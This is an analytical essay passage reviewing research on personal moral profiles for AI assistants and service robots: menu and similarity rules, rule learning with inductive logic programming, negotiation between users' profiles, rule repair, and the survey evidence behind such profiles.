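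For all other situations, Donati and colleagues leave the mechanism to whoever designs or configures the assistant. The simplest options they mention are doing nothing and picking an action at random. However, doing nothing in the electronic queue means keeping Anna's place, which is what the assistant would do if she had refused to swap.

### Carrying a choice from one menu to another

Donati and colleagues also list four candidate rules. The names below are only for convenience, and "action" here means an action's four ratings.

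| Rule | When it applies | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller-menu rule | The new menu contains every action on a stored menu | Repeats the stored choice |
| Larger-menu rule | A stored menu contains every action on the new menu, and the stored choice is still available | Repeats the stored choice |
| Nearest-setting rule | Several stored dispositions could apply | Follows the one with the closest setting |
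| Nearest-menu rule | Several stored dispositions could apply | Follows the one with the closest menu |

The larger-menu rule follows from condition α. Under this condition, someone who picks an action from a menu also picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose Anna could swap places, keep her place or ask a clerk to open a second desk, and she chose to swap. If there is no clerk next time, the assistant should swap under this rule.

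The smaller-menu rule has no such support. Suppose Anna's recorded choice was to swap when she could only swap or keep her place. When a clerk is available, the rule still leads to a swap, although she might prefer to ask for the second desk, which would help everyone. The rule can never select an action missing from the stored menu.

Condition α does support the weaker conclusion that Anna will not keep her place. If she did, she would also have to keep it when she could only keep or swap, which would contradict her recorded disposition. An assistant could therefore use choices from smaller menus to rule out actions in larger ones. To choose the swap, it would also need an answer showing that she would rather swap than ask the clerk.

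Even the larger-menu rule is only as reliable as condition α. It gives the wrong answer for people with menu effects, such as a volunteer who takes the medium shift when offered three but the heavier one when offered two. It also needs a restriction that Donati and colleagues do not include. Condition α compares menus in the same setting, but both of their menu rules accept a stored disposition from any setting. Read literally, the rules would let an answer about fruit determine what happens to someone's medical records if the ratings matched.

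Neither menu rule would help much with the existing questionnaire. Its menus have only two actions each, so the larger-menu rule never settles a real choice that an identical menu would not also settle. The smaller-menu rule could apply to at most one in 5,000 of the possible three-action menus.

### Measuring how close two situations are

The nearest-setting rule can use the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two settings differ. The designers first have to decide whether a feature that one setting leaves open counts as a difference. The measure also gives every feature the same weight. Making the private park public switches "private property" off and "public property" on, a distance of two. Keeping the park private but adding that its fruit is for a food bank changes only one feature. The assistant would then treat taking the food bank's fruit as the closer case, because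 the designers happened to describe ownership with two features. For richer descriptions, Donati and colleagues suggest programs that match situations by analogy.

For the nearest-menu rule, they suggest "some elaboration" of the similarity index from the questionnaire. That index compares two denotations, but a menu contains several, so the program would first have to match the actions on one menu with those on the other.

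Both rules choose among stored dispositions that "could manifest", but neither specifies how close a situation has to be for a disposition to count. The closest disposition may also lead to an action that is unavailable in the new situation. For example, Anna's assistant cannot help a clerk with handwritten cards while holding her place in an electronic queue, so it needs a further step to get from "help" to an available action.

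### Whether the assistant swaps

Donati and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the queue. They assume that the queue's setting resembles a stored one, that "swap" resembles the action the user chose there, and that "do nothing" resembles the action she rejected, so the mechanism returns "swap". They do not calculate these similarities or commit to a rule, but they rate both actions, so we can try a rule.

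A natural rule is to take the available action most similar to the one chosen before. Suppose Anna's profile records that she would help the clerk in the post office.

| | Others | Me | Norms | Experience | Similarity to "help" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the clerk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | |
| Swap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 11/18 = 0.611 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9/15 = 0.600 |

The assistant swaps, but by a narrow margin. If the designers had rated "swap" 5 instead of 4 for social norms, its similarity to "help" would be 11/19 = 0.579, and the assistant would keep Anna's place. A stronger social reason to swap would prevent the swap because the rule measures resemblance to an earlier action and counts any rating above that action's as a difference. Raising the rating for consequences for Anna has the same effect. Raising the rating for consequences for others makes "swap" more similar to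 "help", at 12/18 = 0.667.

The result also depends on how the program measures distance between options. If it adds up the differences between their ratings, "swap" is seven points from "help" and "do nothing" is six, so the assistant does nothing.

Most of the problem comes from the personal experience parameter, which the designers rated 1 for helping the clerk and 5 for swapping. Alfieri and colleagues had found this parameter uninformative in the 2023 survey. Without it, "swap" wins both on score, by 10/13 (0.769) to 8/13 (0.615), and on the sum of differences.

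Other answers can support the opposite choice. If Anna would also take fruit from the private park, the action most similar to "grab" is "do nothing", at 8/13 = 0.615, compared with 9/17 = 0.529 for "swap". An assistant that used the highest similarity anywhere in her profile would follow the fruit answer, since 0.615 is greater than 0.611. The nearest-setting rule would probably follow the post office answer, because both queues are in public service places. That seems more sensible, since a difference of 0.004 seems too small to reflect much of Anna's morality.

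### Learning a rule from the answers

Donati and colleagues plan to have a program learn a rule through inductive logic programming (ILP) instead of choosing one by hand, with each stored disposition as an example. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes the inputs as background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The program searches for logical rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. ILP can often work from a handful of examples, and people can read the rules it produces.

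Suppose that the program has three of Anna's choices:

1. Someone in greater need was behind her and she was not late. She swapped.
2. Nobody was in greater need and she was not late. She kept her place.
3. Someone in greater need was behind her and she was late. She kept her place.

The first is a positive example of swapping and the others are negative. "Swap if someone is in greater need" wrongly covers the third case, and "swap if she is not late" wrongly covers the second. Combining the conditions fits all three:

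swap(Q) ← greater_need(Q), not late(Q)

Here Q is any queue and the comma means "and". The designers have to limit which features can appear in a rule, because the search would otherwise be endless. If they leave out lateness, no rule can fit all three choices.

This kind of learning depends on cases that share features. The feature lists for the post office and the private park have nothing in common, so a program that compared them could not tell which of their many differences mattered to Anna. Pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as a park with and without fallen fruit, would be much more informative than thirteen unrelated scenarios.

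ILP can also use the moral ratings. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a system that learns principles from cases on which ethicists agree. In one domain, a car has to decide whether to take over from its driver. Each action has a number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and the program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better one's.

In the first case, the driver steers around an obstacle into a clear lane, and the car should not take over. Taking over and not taking over differ only in how much they respect the driver's autonomy. The program starts with a principle that accepts every preference and tightens it until it excludes the wrong one, which gives "prefer an action that respects autonomy at least as much". In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane, and the car should take over even though this respects autonomy less.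 The principle can't cover this case, so the program adds an alternative. The revised principle is to prefer an action that is better at staying in lane, or one that is at least as good on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

The same method would work with action denotations. Someone who leaves the fruit chooses (5, 2, 5, 4) over (1, 4, 1, 3). The rule "Prefer the action that social norms support more strongly" fits this choice and selects "swap" in the queue. "Prefer the action with the higher rating for consequences for others" fits the choice equally well, but it can't select an action in the queue because both actions there are rated 4. One answer is not enough to choose between these rules. Either would still improve on similarity, since a higher rating for social norms could never count against swapping.

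Anderson and Anderson tested principles from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. The test was fairly easy, because 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists, who agreed every time, worked on the project. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The system learns a consensus among ethicists, and Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Soft ethics consists largely of such decisions, so a personal assistant would have to treat its user as the authority.

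In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care robot learns from a human teacher. A resident asks it to fetch insulin from another resident, and from six labelled cases the robot learns that this is unethical unless it has information that the other resident is not diabetic. The rule is cautious and easy to read. But the only feature the program could use was whether the robot had that information, so the designers had largely determined the rule by choosing that feature. The rule also doesn't require the robot to ask the owner of the insulin.

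The best evidence that ILP can learn one individual's preferences comes from choices with little moral content. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) describes a program that can learn a user's travel preferences from the journeys they choose. In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018), a version of this program learned from people's rankings of nine cars and predicted how they would rank another. The rules it learned for one person put hybrids first, then automatic sedans, then cars with small engines. Its predictions were more accurate on average than an earlier ILP system's. Some people's rankings were circular, so no set of rules could fit all their answers, and the program had to look for the best compromise. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly applies ILASP to pairwise choices made by users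 or by neural networks.

Anna can read a learned rule such as "swap unless I am late" and correct it, which she could hardly do with a similarity score such as 0.611.

### When to ask the user

Donati and colleagues do not list asking the user among their fallbacks, although it is an obvious one. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to suspend operation and ask people for guidance when their automated reasoning failed. A theorem prover can fail to find a proof, but a similarity rule can always select the most similar action, so its designers have to define what counts as failure.

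They could start with three signs that the profile does not settle the matter:

- No stored setting is within a chosen distance of the new one.
- Two stored dispositions of similar closeness lead to different actions.
- Changing any one rating by a point would change the choice.

The queue fails the last test and, if Anna would take the fruit, perhaps the second as well. The assistant should therefore ask her.

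Inconsistent choices are another reason to ask. In GenEth, opposite verdicts from ethicists on two cases with the same numbers indicate that the description needs a new feature or a finer scale. If Anna gave way on Monday but not on Tuesday and the two records are identical, the assistant could ask her what was different. She may have been late, and the designers can then add lateness as a feature.

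An assistant that asks too many questions defeats its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system called LAJIMA that sorts ethical dilemmas into categories, asks users about them and learns their preferences. Using one answer for a whole category reduces the number of questions, but broad categories bring back the risk of applying an answer about fruit to something serious. A designer could set the threshold for asking according to the stakes, so that the assistant guesses about thermostats and asks about anything costly or hard to undo.

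Anna may also be driving or asleep when the question arrives, so the assistant needs a deadline for her answer and a default to use if she misses it. It would be better for her to choose the default in advance than for the designers to choose it.

When Anna replies, the assistant should update its record. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) describes a program that learns when a customer service chatbot's replies are unethical and revises its rule whenever a new case does not fit. The 2026 model would need an adjustment to do this reliably, because if Anna's reasons differed too much from the designers' ratings, it would store nothing and the assistant would ask her the same question next time.

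### Removing unlawful actions

Donati and colleagues expect built-in legal constraints to override a profile, but do not specify when the program should check them, which can affect what it does. Suppose Ben can pick fruit from the tree, gather fallen fruit or leave. His profile records that he would pick from the tree given these three options, but picking is the only one that is illegal. A program that checks the law after choosing would select picking, block it and be left without an action, whereas one that checks the law first would rule out picking and choose between gathering and leaving.

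Checking first is better, but Ben's record does not rank the two remaining actions, and neither menu rule applies once his recorded choice is no longer available. A similarity rule would select whichever lawful action most resembles the unlawful one, so the assistant would do better to ask him.

Answer set programming, the language in which ILASP writes its rules, has hard constraints, which exclude possible solutions, and weak constraints, which rank those that remain. A designer could write the law as hard constraints and let the program learn only the weak ones from the user. Even a strong preference could then not make an excluded action available. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a tool that also learns legal decisions from examples, but it seems safer to write an assistant's hard constraints by hand, since a learned rule may permit an unlawful action that resembles none of its examples.

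The legal check has to examine the actions themselves, not their denotations. Since the 2026 ratings leave out the law, the same four numbers could describe a lawful action in one place and a crime in another. The law may also determine the outcome regardless of Anna's profile. If an office must give priority to people in wheelchairs, "do nothing" is not an option, and Anna's place goes to the man behind her.

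Dyoub and colleagues hope to build a healthcare assistant that learns each patient's preferences and checks whether they are ethical before fulfilling them. Such a check could stop the assistant from acting on lawful but unkind preferences, which Donati and colleagues would allow. It would also require someone other than the patient to decide which of her lawful preferences are acceptable.

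## Deciding between people with different moral profiles

Anna's assistant uses only her profile to decide whether to swap places. The man in the wheelchair may also have an assistant, with a profile that ranks people's needs differently. In a hospital or shopping centre, one robot may have to serve them both. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values, from social aggregation, which deals with the differing values of many people. An assistant with a single user needs only moral aggregation, but an agent that serves several people needs both.

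### One robot, two users

Nele Reichert, Mashal Afzal Memon, Marco Autili and Nico Hochgeschwender study such a robot in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*. The robot is guiding Alice in a shopping mall. She has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks the robot to take him to the pharmacy.

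Each user's profile ranks, from 1 to 5, how strongly people with a given condition should have precedence in this context:

| Give precedence to people | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| who are elderly | 2 | 4 |
| who are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The ranks apply to everybody, so Alice's 4 for small children covers other people's children as well as her own. The "ethical impact" of serving someone is the sum of the ranks for the conditions true of that person. Alice's claim scores 4 + 3 = 7 by her own ranks, and Bob's scores 2. Her claim scores 5 + 3 = 8 by Bob's ranks, and his scores 4. Alice's claim scores higher under both profiles, so the robot should keep guiding her.

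The robot reaches a decision by "self-negotiation". It makes an offer for one user, evaluates it with the other user's profile, and then swaps their roles. An offer consists of the user's goal and some of their conditions, and each new offer reveals one more condition. The robot accepts an offer for the receiving user if, by that user's ranks, the conditions revealed so far score higher than all of that user's own conditions together.

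The person who interrupts makes the first offer. Bob's age scores 2 against Alice's 7, so her side rejects it. If the robot then reveals Alice's child, Bob's side accepts, because the child scores 5 by Bob's ranks and his age scores only 4. If the two sides can't agree, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served.

### When the order matters

The order in which the robot reveals conditions can change the result. Suppose it is serving Bob when Alice interrupts. If it reveals her child first, Bob's side accepts and the robot switches to Alice. If it reveals her urgency first, the score is 3 against 4, and Bob's side does not accept. Under the published formula, a receiver who does not accept may continue only if he has more conditions than the current offer contains. Bob has one condition and the offer contains one, so he quits. The robot then stays with Bob by default, although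 Alice ranks first under both profiles.

The explanation that accompanies the formula differs slightly, in that a user quits only when he has no further conditions to reveal. Bob could then still mention his age, Alice's side would reject that, and the robot would reveal the child as well and reach agreement. But the problem returns with a third condition. If Alice also has crowd anxiety, and the robot reveals that first and her urgency second, the two score 1 + 3 = 4 by Bob's ranks, which only ties with his age. Bob has nothing more to reveal, so he quits before the robot reveals the child.

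Reichert and colleagues do not specify an order. They prefer step-by-step offers to a single calculation because the steps make the decision easier to explain. However, Alice would hardly be satisfied to hear that her child came too late in the list. Since one robot already holds both users' data, it could compare their complete claims at once, and the order would no longer matter.

This comparison would also reveal a case that the offers hide. Suppose Alice's only condition is her child and Bob's only condition is a health problem. Alice's ranks put Bob first (5 against 4), and Bob's ranks put Alice first (5 against 3). Each would give way to the other, so whoever interrupts gets the robot. Reichert and colleagues describe an agreement as what "both users would consider the most ethical outcome", but here the person who gets the robot ranked the other's condition higher.

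### Ninety correct answers

To test the framework, Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand what should happen for each of the 45 pairs, with each member once as the user being served and once as the one interrupting. The program gave the expected outcome in all 90 cases. In separate tests with randomly generated profiles, a decision took about 1 second with ten dispositions and few active conditions, and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds with a hundred of each. Loading the interrupting user's data took about a second of this.

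The speed is good enough for a robot in a mall. The perfect score is less informative, because the expected outcomes came from the same profiles and conditions that the program used. It is good evidence that the program calculates what its designers intended, but only real users could tell them whether an elderly man who has to wait would find the decision fair. Reichert and colleagues plan to ask some.

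They also report that swapping the two roles never changed the outcome for any pair. The example of the child and the health problem shows that this cannot be true of all possible pairs, so presumably no pair among their ten users was like that one.

### Two robots at a lift

The framework grew out of an earlier system in which each person has their own robot. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots that push passengers' wheelchairs through an airport and reach a lift with room for only one of them. Neither robot sees the other user's profile. The robots exchange only conditions, starting with those their own user's profile grades highest, and delete them afterwards.

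A robot that has run out of conditions sends an "empty offer", which keeps the negotiation open until the other robot has finished, so Alice's child would always come up eventually. If no grade is negative, the order of offers can affect who wins only when each user would give way to the other's full claim.

Memon and colleagues ran the system on two real robots with ten invented users, in an airport and a hospital setting. The robots reached agreement in 77.8 per cent of 180 airport runs and 73.3 per cent of 180 hospital runs, taking 0.67 seconds on average. All results matched the outcomes that one researcher had worked out by hand and a second had checked independently, but these expected outcomes were also derived from the invented profiles.

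Two of these users are also called Alice and Bob. This Alice is a pregnant athlete with an injured leg, and this Bob is a retired teacher with age-related health problems. They reach no agreement in the airport, while in the hospital Bob gives way. The published grades reproduce both results if her prenatal care and his health problems each count as a medical need:

| | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
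|---|---|---|
| Airport, by Alice's grades | 13 | 10 |
| Airport, by Bob's grades | 9 | 14 |
| Hospital, by Alice's grades | 17 | 16 |
| Hospital, by Bob's grades | 14 | 13 |

In the hospital example, Alice wins by one point. Bob's robot accepts only after Alice's robot has revealed all five of her conditions, including her emotional distress. Memon and colleagues designed the gradual offers to disclose no more than necessary, but when two claims are close, a robot may have to reveal all of its user's conditions.

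The result also depends on how the designers divide up a person's circumstances. Bob's profile gives Alice 3 points for being pregnant and 4 for needing prenatal care. If the designers had treated these as one condition, worth 3 points in both profiles as pregnancy is, her claim would have scored 10 against his 13 under Bob's profile, and 13 against his 16 under her own. Her robot would have given way, and Bob would have gone first.

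### What the sums assume

People use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may express as much concern as another's 5. This is a familiar objection to adding up people's ratings, but it does not directly apply to either system, because each comparison uses only one person's numbers. Both papers appeal to utilitarianism, but neither system adds up the benefits to everyone, as a utilitarian would.

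However, the systems cannot decide between users when each favours their own claim. In the airport example, Alice grades her own claim 3 points above Bob's, and Bob grades his 5 points above hers. Choosing Bob because his margin is larger would require the two scales to be comparable, and would reward anyone who used the extremes of the scale. First come, first served avoids these problems, but it ignores both profiles.

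Comparability is also a problem within a single profile. Reichert and colleagues formally define a profile as an ordering of dispositions, but adding the ranks requires more than an order. By the first Bob's ranks, a person with crowd anxiety and an urgent need scores 1 + 3 = 4, the same as an elderly person. If Bob had ranked anxiety 2 instead of 1, the order of his dispositions would be the same, but the total would be 5 and he would give way.

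Adding ranks also lets several weak claims outweigh a strong one. The first Alice ranks health conditions highest, at 5, but a person who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds scores 3 + 3 = 6 and goes ahead of someone with a heart condition. She may agree with that result, but nobody asked her about the combination. A strict priority list would put the person with the heart condition first, however many lesser needs the other person had.

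False claims are a more practical worry. Every rank in the self-negotiation framework is at least 1, so each extra condition raises a person's score, and an undetected lie can only help. Reichert and colleagues would have the robot verify some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm a flight time, and infer others from its sensors. Otherwise they assume that users cooperate, and leave deliberate deception to future work. But no document that people normally carry would confirm a claim of crowd anxiety. Honest users who keep an illness private are also at a disadvantage, because the robot leaves out whatever they withhold.

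A user can also gain without lying about any need. Her ranks determine when she gives way, but don't affect whether the other person's profile accepts her complete claim. Someone who gives her own conditions a 5 and all others a 1 will rarely wait for anybody, while generous users will often wait for her. Gauthier's constrained maximisers protect themselves from such people by recognising them, but users can't do this here because profiles stay private. To discourage this behaviour, a designer could let users rank conditions only before they know which will apply to them, although users can predict some conditions, such as being elderly.

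With three or more users, the pairwise results may not give a consistent order. Anna might give way to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Anna, because each judges by different ranks. Reichert and colleagues propose combining pairwise negotiations but leave open how to do so. For instance, several newcomers may agree which of them should go first while the person being served disagrees. A vote would settle that case against the person being served. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that combining stakeholders' preferences with a method that is not robust can lead to a tyranny of the majority.

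### Repairing the rules

People can also state rules instead of numbers, and a program can then look for a version of the rules that respects everyone's. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, do this with Horn rules, which have one or more conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion. In their example, a police robot finds a child smoking in a supermarket where smoking is forbidden. Two people have given it these rules:

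1. illegal activity → call the police
2. illegal activity ∧ child → alert the parents

Both people accept that the robot should not do both things, and that nobody is both a child and an adult. In the child's case, the rules require both. The algorithm keeps the narrower rule and adds a condition to the broader one:

illegal activity ∧ adult → call the police

This follows the legal principle that a special law overrides a general one. The two rules no longer clash, and each person keeps at least part of what they asked for, as Ozaki and colleagues require of any common ground. They also require that every rule in the common ground be traceable to someone's original rule, that none directly oppose anyone's rule, and that rules that were compatible from the start stay unchanged. Finally, they exclude irrelevant repairs, such as calling the police only when the robot's battery is low.

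The repair makes the robot more dependent on what it can observe. Under the original rule it would call the police about any illegal activity, but now it first has to establish that the culprit is an adult. If it sees only a figure in a hood, neither rule applies. The principle also favours the narrower rule whatever its merits, so "If an employee does something illegal, say nothing" would create an exception just as easily.

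If one person wants the police called for any illegal activity and the other wants the parents alerted for any illegal activity, there is no narrower rule to turn into an exception. Ozaki and colleagues count this as a true conflict and think the two people should consider exceptions further before a program tries to reconcile their rules. A common ground always exists if there is no such conflict, no rule is redundant and the rules do not form a cycle. There may be more than one, and the algorithm finds one efficiently.

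The method would not have helped the robot in the mall choose between the rules "if a person with a small child is waiting, serve her first" and "if an elderly person is waiting, serve him first". Ozaki and colleagues define such rules as coherent because neither condition implies the other, so the common ground includes both unchanged. When Alice and Bob are both waiting, the robot has two incompatible instructions, much like a single agent in a moral dilemma.

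### A middle ground between preferences

*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) extends the idea to people who compare options. Its example comes from the Moral Machine survey, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another prefers the reverse. As a middle ground, George and Ozaki suggest the statement that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children, with no dogs. This follows from the first person's preference, and the second can accept it if she made her choice because of the dogs.

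In general, a middle ground must be consistent. Each statement in it must follow from what at least one person said and be compatible with each individual statement that anyone made. The middle ground should also be as strong as these conditions allow, and if the original statements were compatible, it must be equivalent to all of them together.

George and Ozaki model each person's outlook by ranking features in order of importance. A lexicographic model has one feature at each level. In a hierarchical model, several features can share a level, where they may be added together. Alice could then put health at the top, with urgency and crowd anxiety added together below it but never outweighing it. This flexibility makes the computation harder. With lexicographic models, a program can quickly find out whether a middle ground exists, and with six features it needs to examine only twelve candidate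 statements. With hierarchical models, even checking that one person's statements are consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

George and Ozaki prove that there is sometimes no middle ground between two people. Their proof uses two people who each care about a single feature. For example, one might think that only age matters and the other that only urgency does. In other cases, there are two middle grounds that contradict each other. In their proof of this, one follows from the first person's statements and the other from the second person's, so choosing between them means favoring one person.

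Even a unique middle ground may not settle the original question. The statement about the adults and children doesn't determine which group to save when the dogs are also in the car's way. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to base a decision on, but a robot with two people waiting still has to choose which one to take first.

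## Testing the models against real moral situations

A robot depends on profiles that designers build from people's answers to moral scenarios, whether it serves one person or several. Those answers can mislead because a scenario may not measure what its designers intended, and because respondents may answer differently a week later or may not act as they said they would. Donati and colleagues published their 2026 model without data, so the evidence on these problems comes from earlier surveys in the same project and from studies of other moral choices.

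### Profiles from personality

The L'Aquila project began by measuring personality. For the 2022 survey, Alfieri and colleagues recruited 330 students, removed 13 with extreme scores and analysed the remaining 317, whose average age was 20.5. The questionnaire measured honesty, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism. It also measured idealism (the belief that one should never harm others), relativism (the belief that right and wrong vary with the situation) and normativism (a worldview that stresses external norms such as law and order).

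A clustering program then grouped students with similar scores. With two groups, it produced 210 "virtuous" students and 107 "opportunists". The opportunists reported more copyright infringement, less caution online and more privacy violations, such as using a friend's photo without permission. With four groups, the program separated "legalist", "sensible", "virtuous" and "opportunist" students, but the first three did not differ in how often they violated other people's privacy.

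The differences between the two groups are statistically clear, but group membership predicts little about an individual student. On the published figures, a student's group accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in copyright infringement, 8 per cent in privacy violations and 2 per cent in caution. If we picked one student at random from each group, the opportunist would have reported more copyright infringement only about two times in three.

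In the 2022 paper, a statistical check assigned 98.7 per cent of students to the correct group. The check used the same seven scores that had defined the groups, so the result is evidence that the groups are distinct, not that they predict behaviour. Students also reported their own behaviour in the same 15-minute questionnaire. A student who wanted to look good could do so in both parts, which would make personality seem more predictive than it is.

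A year later the project abandoned this approach because of its "poor predictive powers". Alfieri and colleagues had come to think that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian is not enough to predict what she would do in a particular situation.

### The pilot of the thirteen scenarios

The new questionnaire asked about particular situations instead. In the 2023 pilot, 122 people started it and 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. The designers wrote some scenarios to test one of the four parameters. They meant the post office to test concern for others, a donation request from Wikipedia to test concern for oneself, a lost wallet containing €1,000 to test personal experience, and the fruit in the private park to test respect for the law.

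Alfieri and colleagues report that the scenarios worked as expected, but the published averages support this only weakly. Of the 88 respondents, 76 (86 per cent) would not take the fruit. They rated respect for the law 4.04 on average and personal experience 4.01, a negligible difference given that individual ratings typically varied by more than a point. In another scenario, the respondent learns of a lie that damages the reputation of someone she knows. The 14 people who would not tell the victim rated consequences for themselves 4.36 on average, and Alfieri and colleagues infer that worry about those consequences explains their silence. But the same people rated personal experience even higher, at 4.43.

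The average rating for personal experience, which Alfieri and colleagues themselves found uninformative, was above 4 in every result they published:

| Choice | People | Average rating of personal experience |
|---|---|---|
| Would not take the fruit | 76 | 4.01 |
| Would encourage a roommate to shower less during water rationing | 70 | 4.11 |
| Would tell the victim about the lie | 74 | 4.20 |
| Would not secretly raise their own exam grades | 83 | 4.23 |
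| Would not tell the victim about the lie | 14 | 4.43 |
| Would give money to Wikipedia | 10 | 4.70 |

The choices also do little to distinguish people, because between 80 and 94 per cent of respondents gave the same answer in each of these five scenarios. A program that always gave the majority's answer, using no information about the respondent, would be right 381 times out of 440, or 87 per cent. A personal profile is worth building only if it predicts answers more accurately than that, and it can do much better only on questions that divide people more evenly.

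### An average refusal in the similarity test

The pilot makes it possible to try the 2026 similarity test, which compares a respondent's reasons with the designers' ratings of her choice, on some real answers. The pilot asked about the law, not social norms, so we have to treat the one as a stand-in for the other. The average reasons for refusing the fruit then compare with the designers' ratings as follows:

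| | Others | Me | Norms | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' ratings of "not grab" | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | |
| Average reasons in the pilot | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.04 | 4.01 | |
| Smaller number | 3.42 | 2 | 4.04 | 4 | 13.46 |
| Larger number | 5 | 3.76 | 5 | 4.01 | 17.77 |

The index is 13.46/17.77, or about 0.76, which is above the 0.7 that Donati and colleagues use in their example. The same reasons score only 0.57 when compared with the ratings of "grab". On average, people who refuse the fruit give reasons that fit refusing it better than taking it.

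This does not mean that most of the 76 would pass. If one respondent rated the reasons (5, 5, 3, 3) and another rated them (1, 3, 5, 5), they would score 0.68 and 0.67, and the program would reject both. Their average is (3, 4, 4, 4), which is not far from the pilot's and scores 0.72. A group can therefore pass on average even if everyone in it fails. We would need the individual answers to know how many people would keep their records, and the pilot paper gives only summaries.

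The paper also gives no ratings for the 12 people who would take the fruit. Their reasons would be a harder test, because far fewer sets of reasons pass when the choice is "grab" than when it is "not grab". The pilot's wording is also a problem, because it asked people whether they would "steal" the fruit, and some of the 76 might have agreed to "grab" it.

### Choices with and without reasons

In the Moral Machine survey, people choose whom a self-driving car should save but are not asked why. Researchers infer what people care about from their choices, though a single choice reveals little. Someone who saves two children instead of one old man may care about age or about numbers, and researchers need further choices, such as two old men against one child, to find out which.

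The inference is reasonable when many choices vary the same few features, but the thirteen L'Aquila scenarios have almost no features in common. Asking for reasons is a sensible way to get more out of each answer, although the profile then depends on how well people know their own motives. Nearly everyone rated experience highly, which suggests that they may not find the question easy to answer.

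The two surveys also have different aims. The Moral Machine aims to find out what society expects of self-driving cars, so its researchers can average out careless or odd answers across many people. That isn't possible for an assistant that serves one person, because there are no other people's answers to include in the average.

### Judgements about jumping a queue

Awad and colleagues studied a situation much closer to Anna's. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read short cases, 25 in all, about a queue at a deli, at airport security or outside a bathroom. In one case, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants a new one. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

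For each case, people said whether it was acceptable to cut the line. On a scale from −50 to +50, they also rated how much better or worse off this would make the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line together, as well as the effect if everyone in that situation cut in. Half of the participants gave the ratings first and half gave their verdicts first, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. This is encouraging for the L'Aquila questionnaire, because it suggests that asking people about consequences does not change their verdicts.

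The approval rate varied by degrees from case to case. Neither "nobody may cut in" nor the subtler rule that people may cut in if they don't want the main service fits this pattern. The subtler rule would allow the man with the dropped spoon to go ahead but not someone ordering a sandwich. The rating for "what if everyone did this?" was more closely related to the verdicts than any other rating. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect.

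Both results are hard to represent with the 2026 model's four parameters. None of them represents what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and "consequences for others" combines the benefit to the person who moves up with the harm to everyone behind. If Anna judges as these participants did, a single combined number would hide the part that matters to her.

Awad and colleagues take the gradual pattern as a first sign that people were not applying a simple rule, but each person could answer only yes or no, so the pattern does not show how individuals decided. If 60 per cent approve of letting someone cut in, everyone may have weighed the case carefully and found it close, or 60 per cent may have followed one simple rule and 40 per cent another. The distinction may not matter much for a study of public opinion, but a designer of personal profiles would need to know which explanation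 is correct.

The study led to an extension of CP-nets, the networks of preferences that hold other things equal. A SEP-net has three kinds of variable:

- Scenario variables, such as the place and the reason for cutting in, describe the situation. They depend on nothing else, and nobody has to rank their values.
- Evaluation variables, such as the cost to the last person in line, can depend on scenario variables and on one another. A function supplies an estimate for each.
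- Preference variables, here just whether cutting in is acceptable, can depend on variables of any kind. Each has a table that ranks its values, as in an ordinary CP-net.

To reach a verdict, a program fixes the scenario, estimates the evaluations and looks up the preferred value in the table. For the dropped spoon, it might estimate that nobody in line loses much and that little would change if everyone did the same. The table would then rank "acceptable" first. The network compares two outcomes only if they belong to the same scenario and both use the estimated evaluations.

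Awad and colleagues model two routes from a scenario to a verdict. They found that the airport affected verdicts directly, and they model this route as fast, rule-like thinking. The other route goes through the respondents' evaluations and represents slower deliberation. It resembles the 2026 model's path from a setting through moral ratings to a choice, except that here the respondents supply the ratings themselves.

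Awad and colleagues used statistical tests to decide which variables to connect, but did not test how well the finished network predicts new verdicts. Because they pooled everyone's answers, the network models a typical participant. A SEP-net for Anna would need enough of her own answers to fill in its tables.

### Asking the same question again

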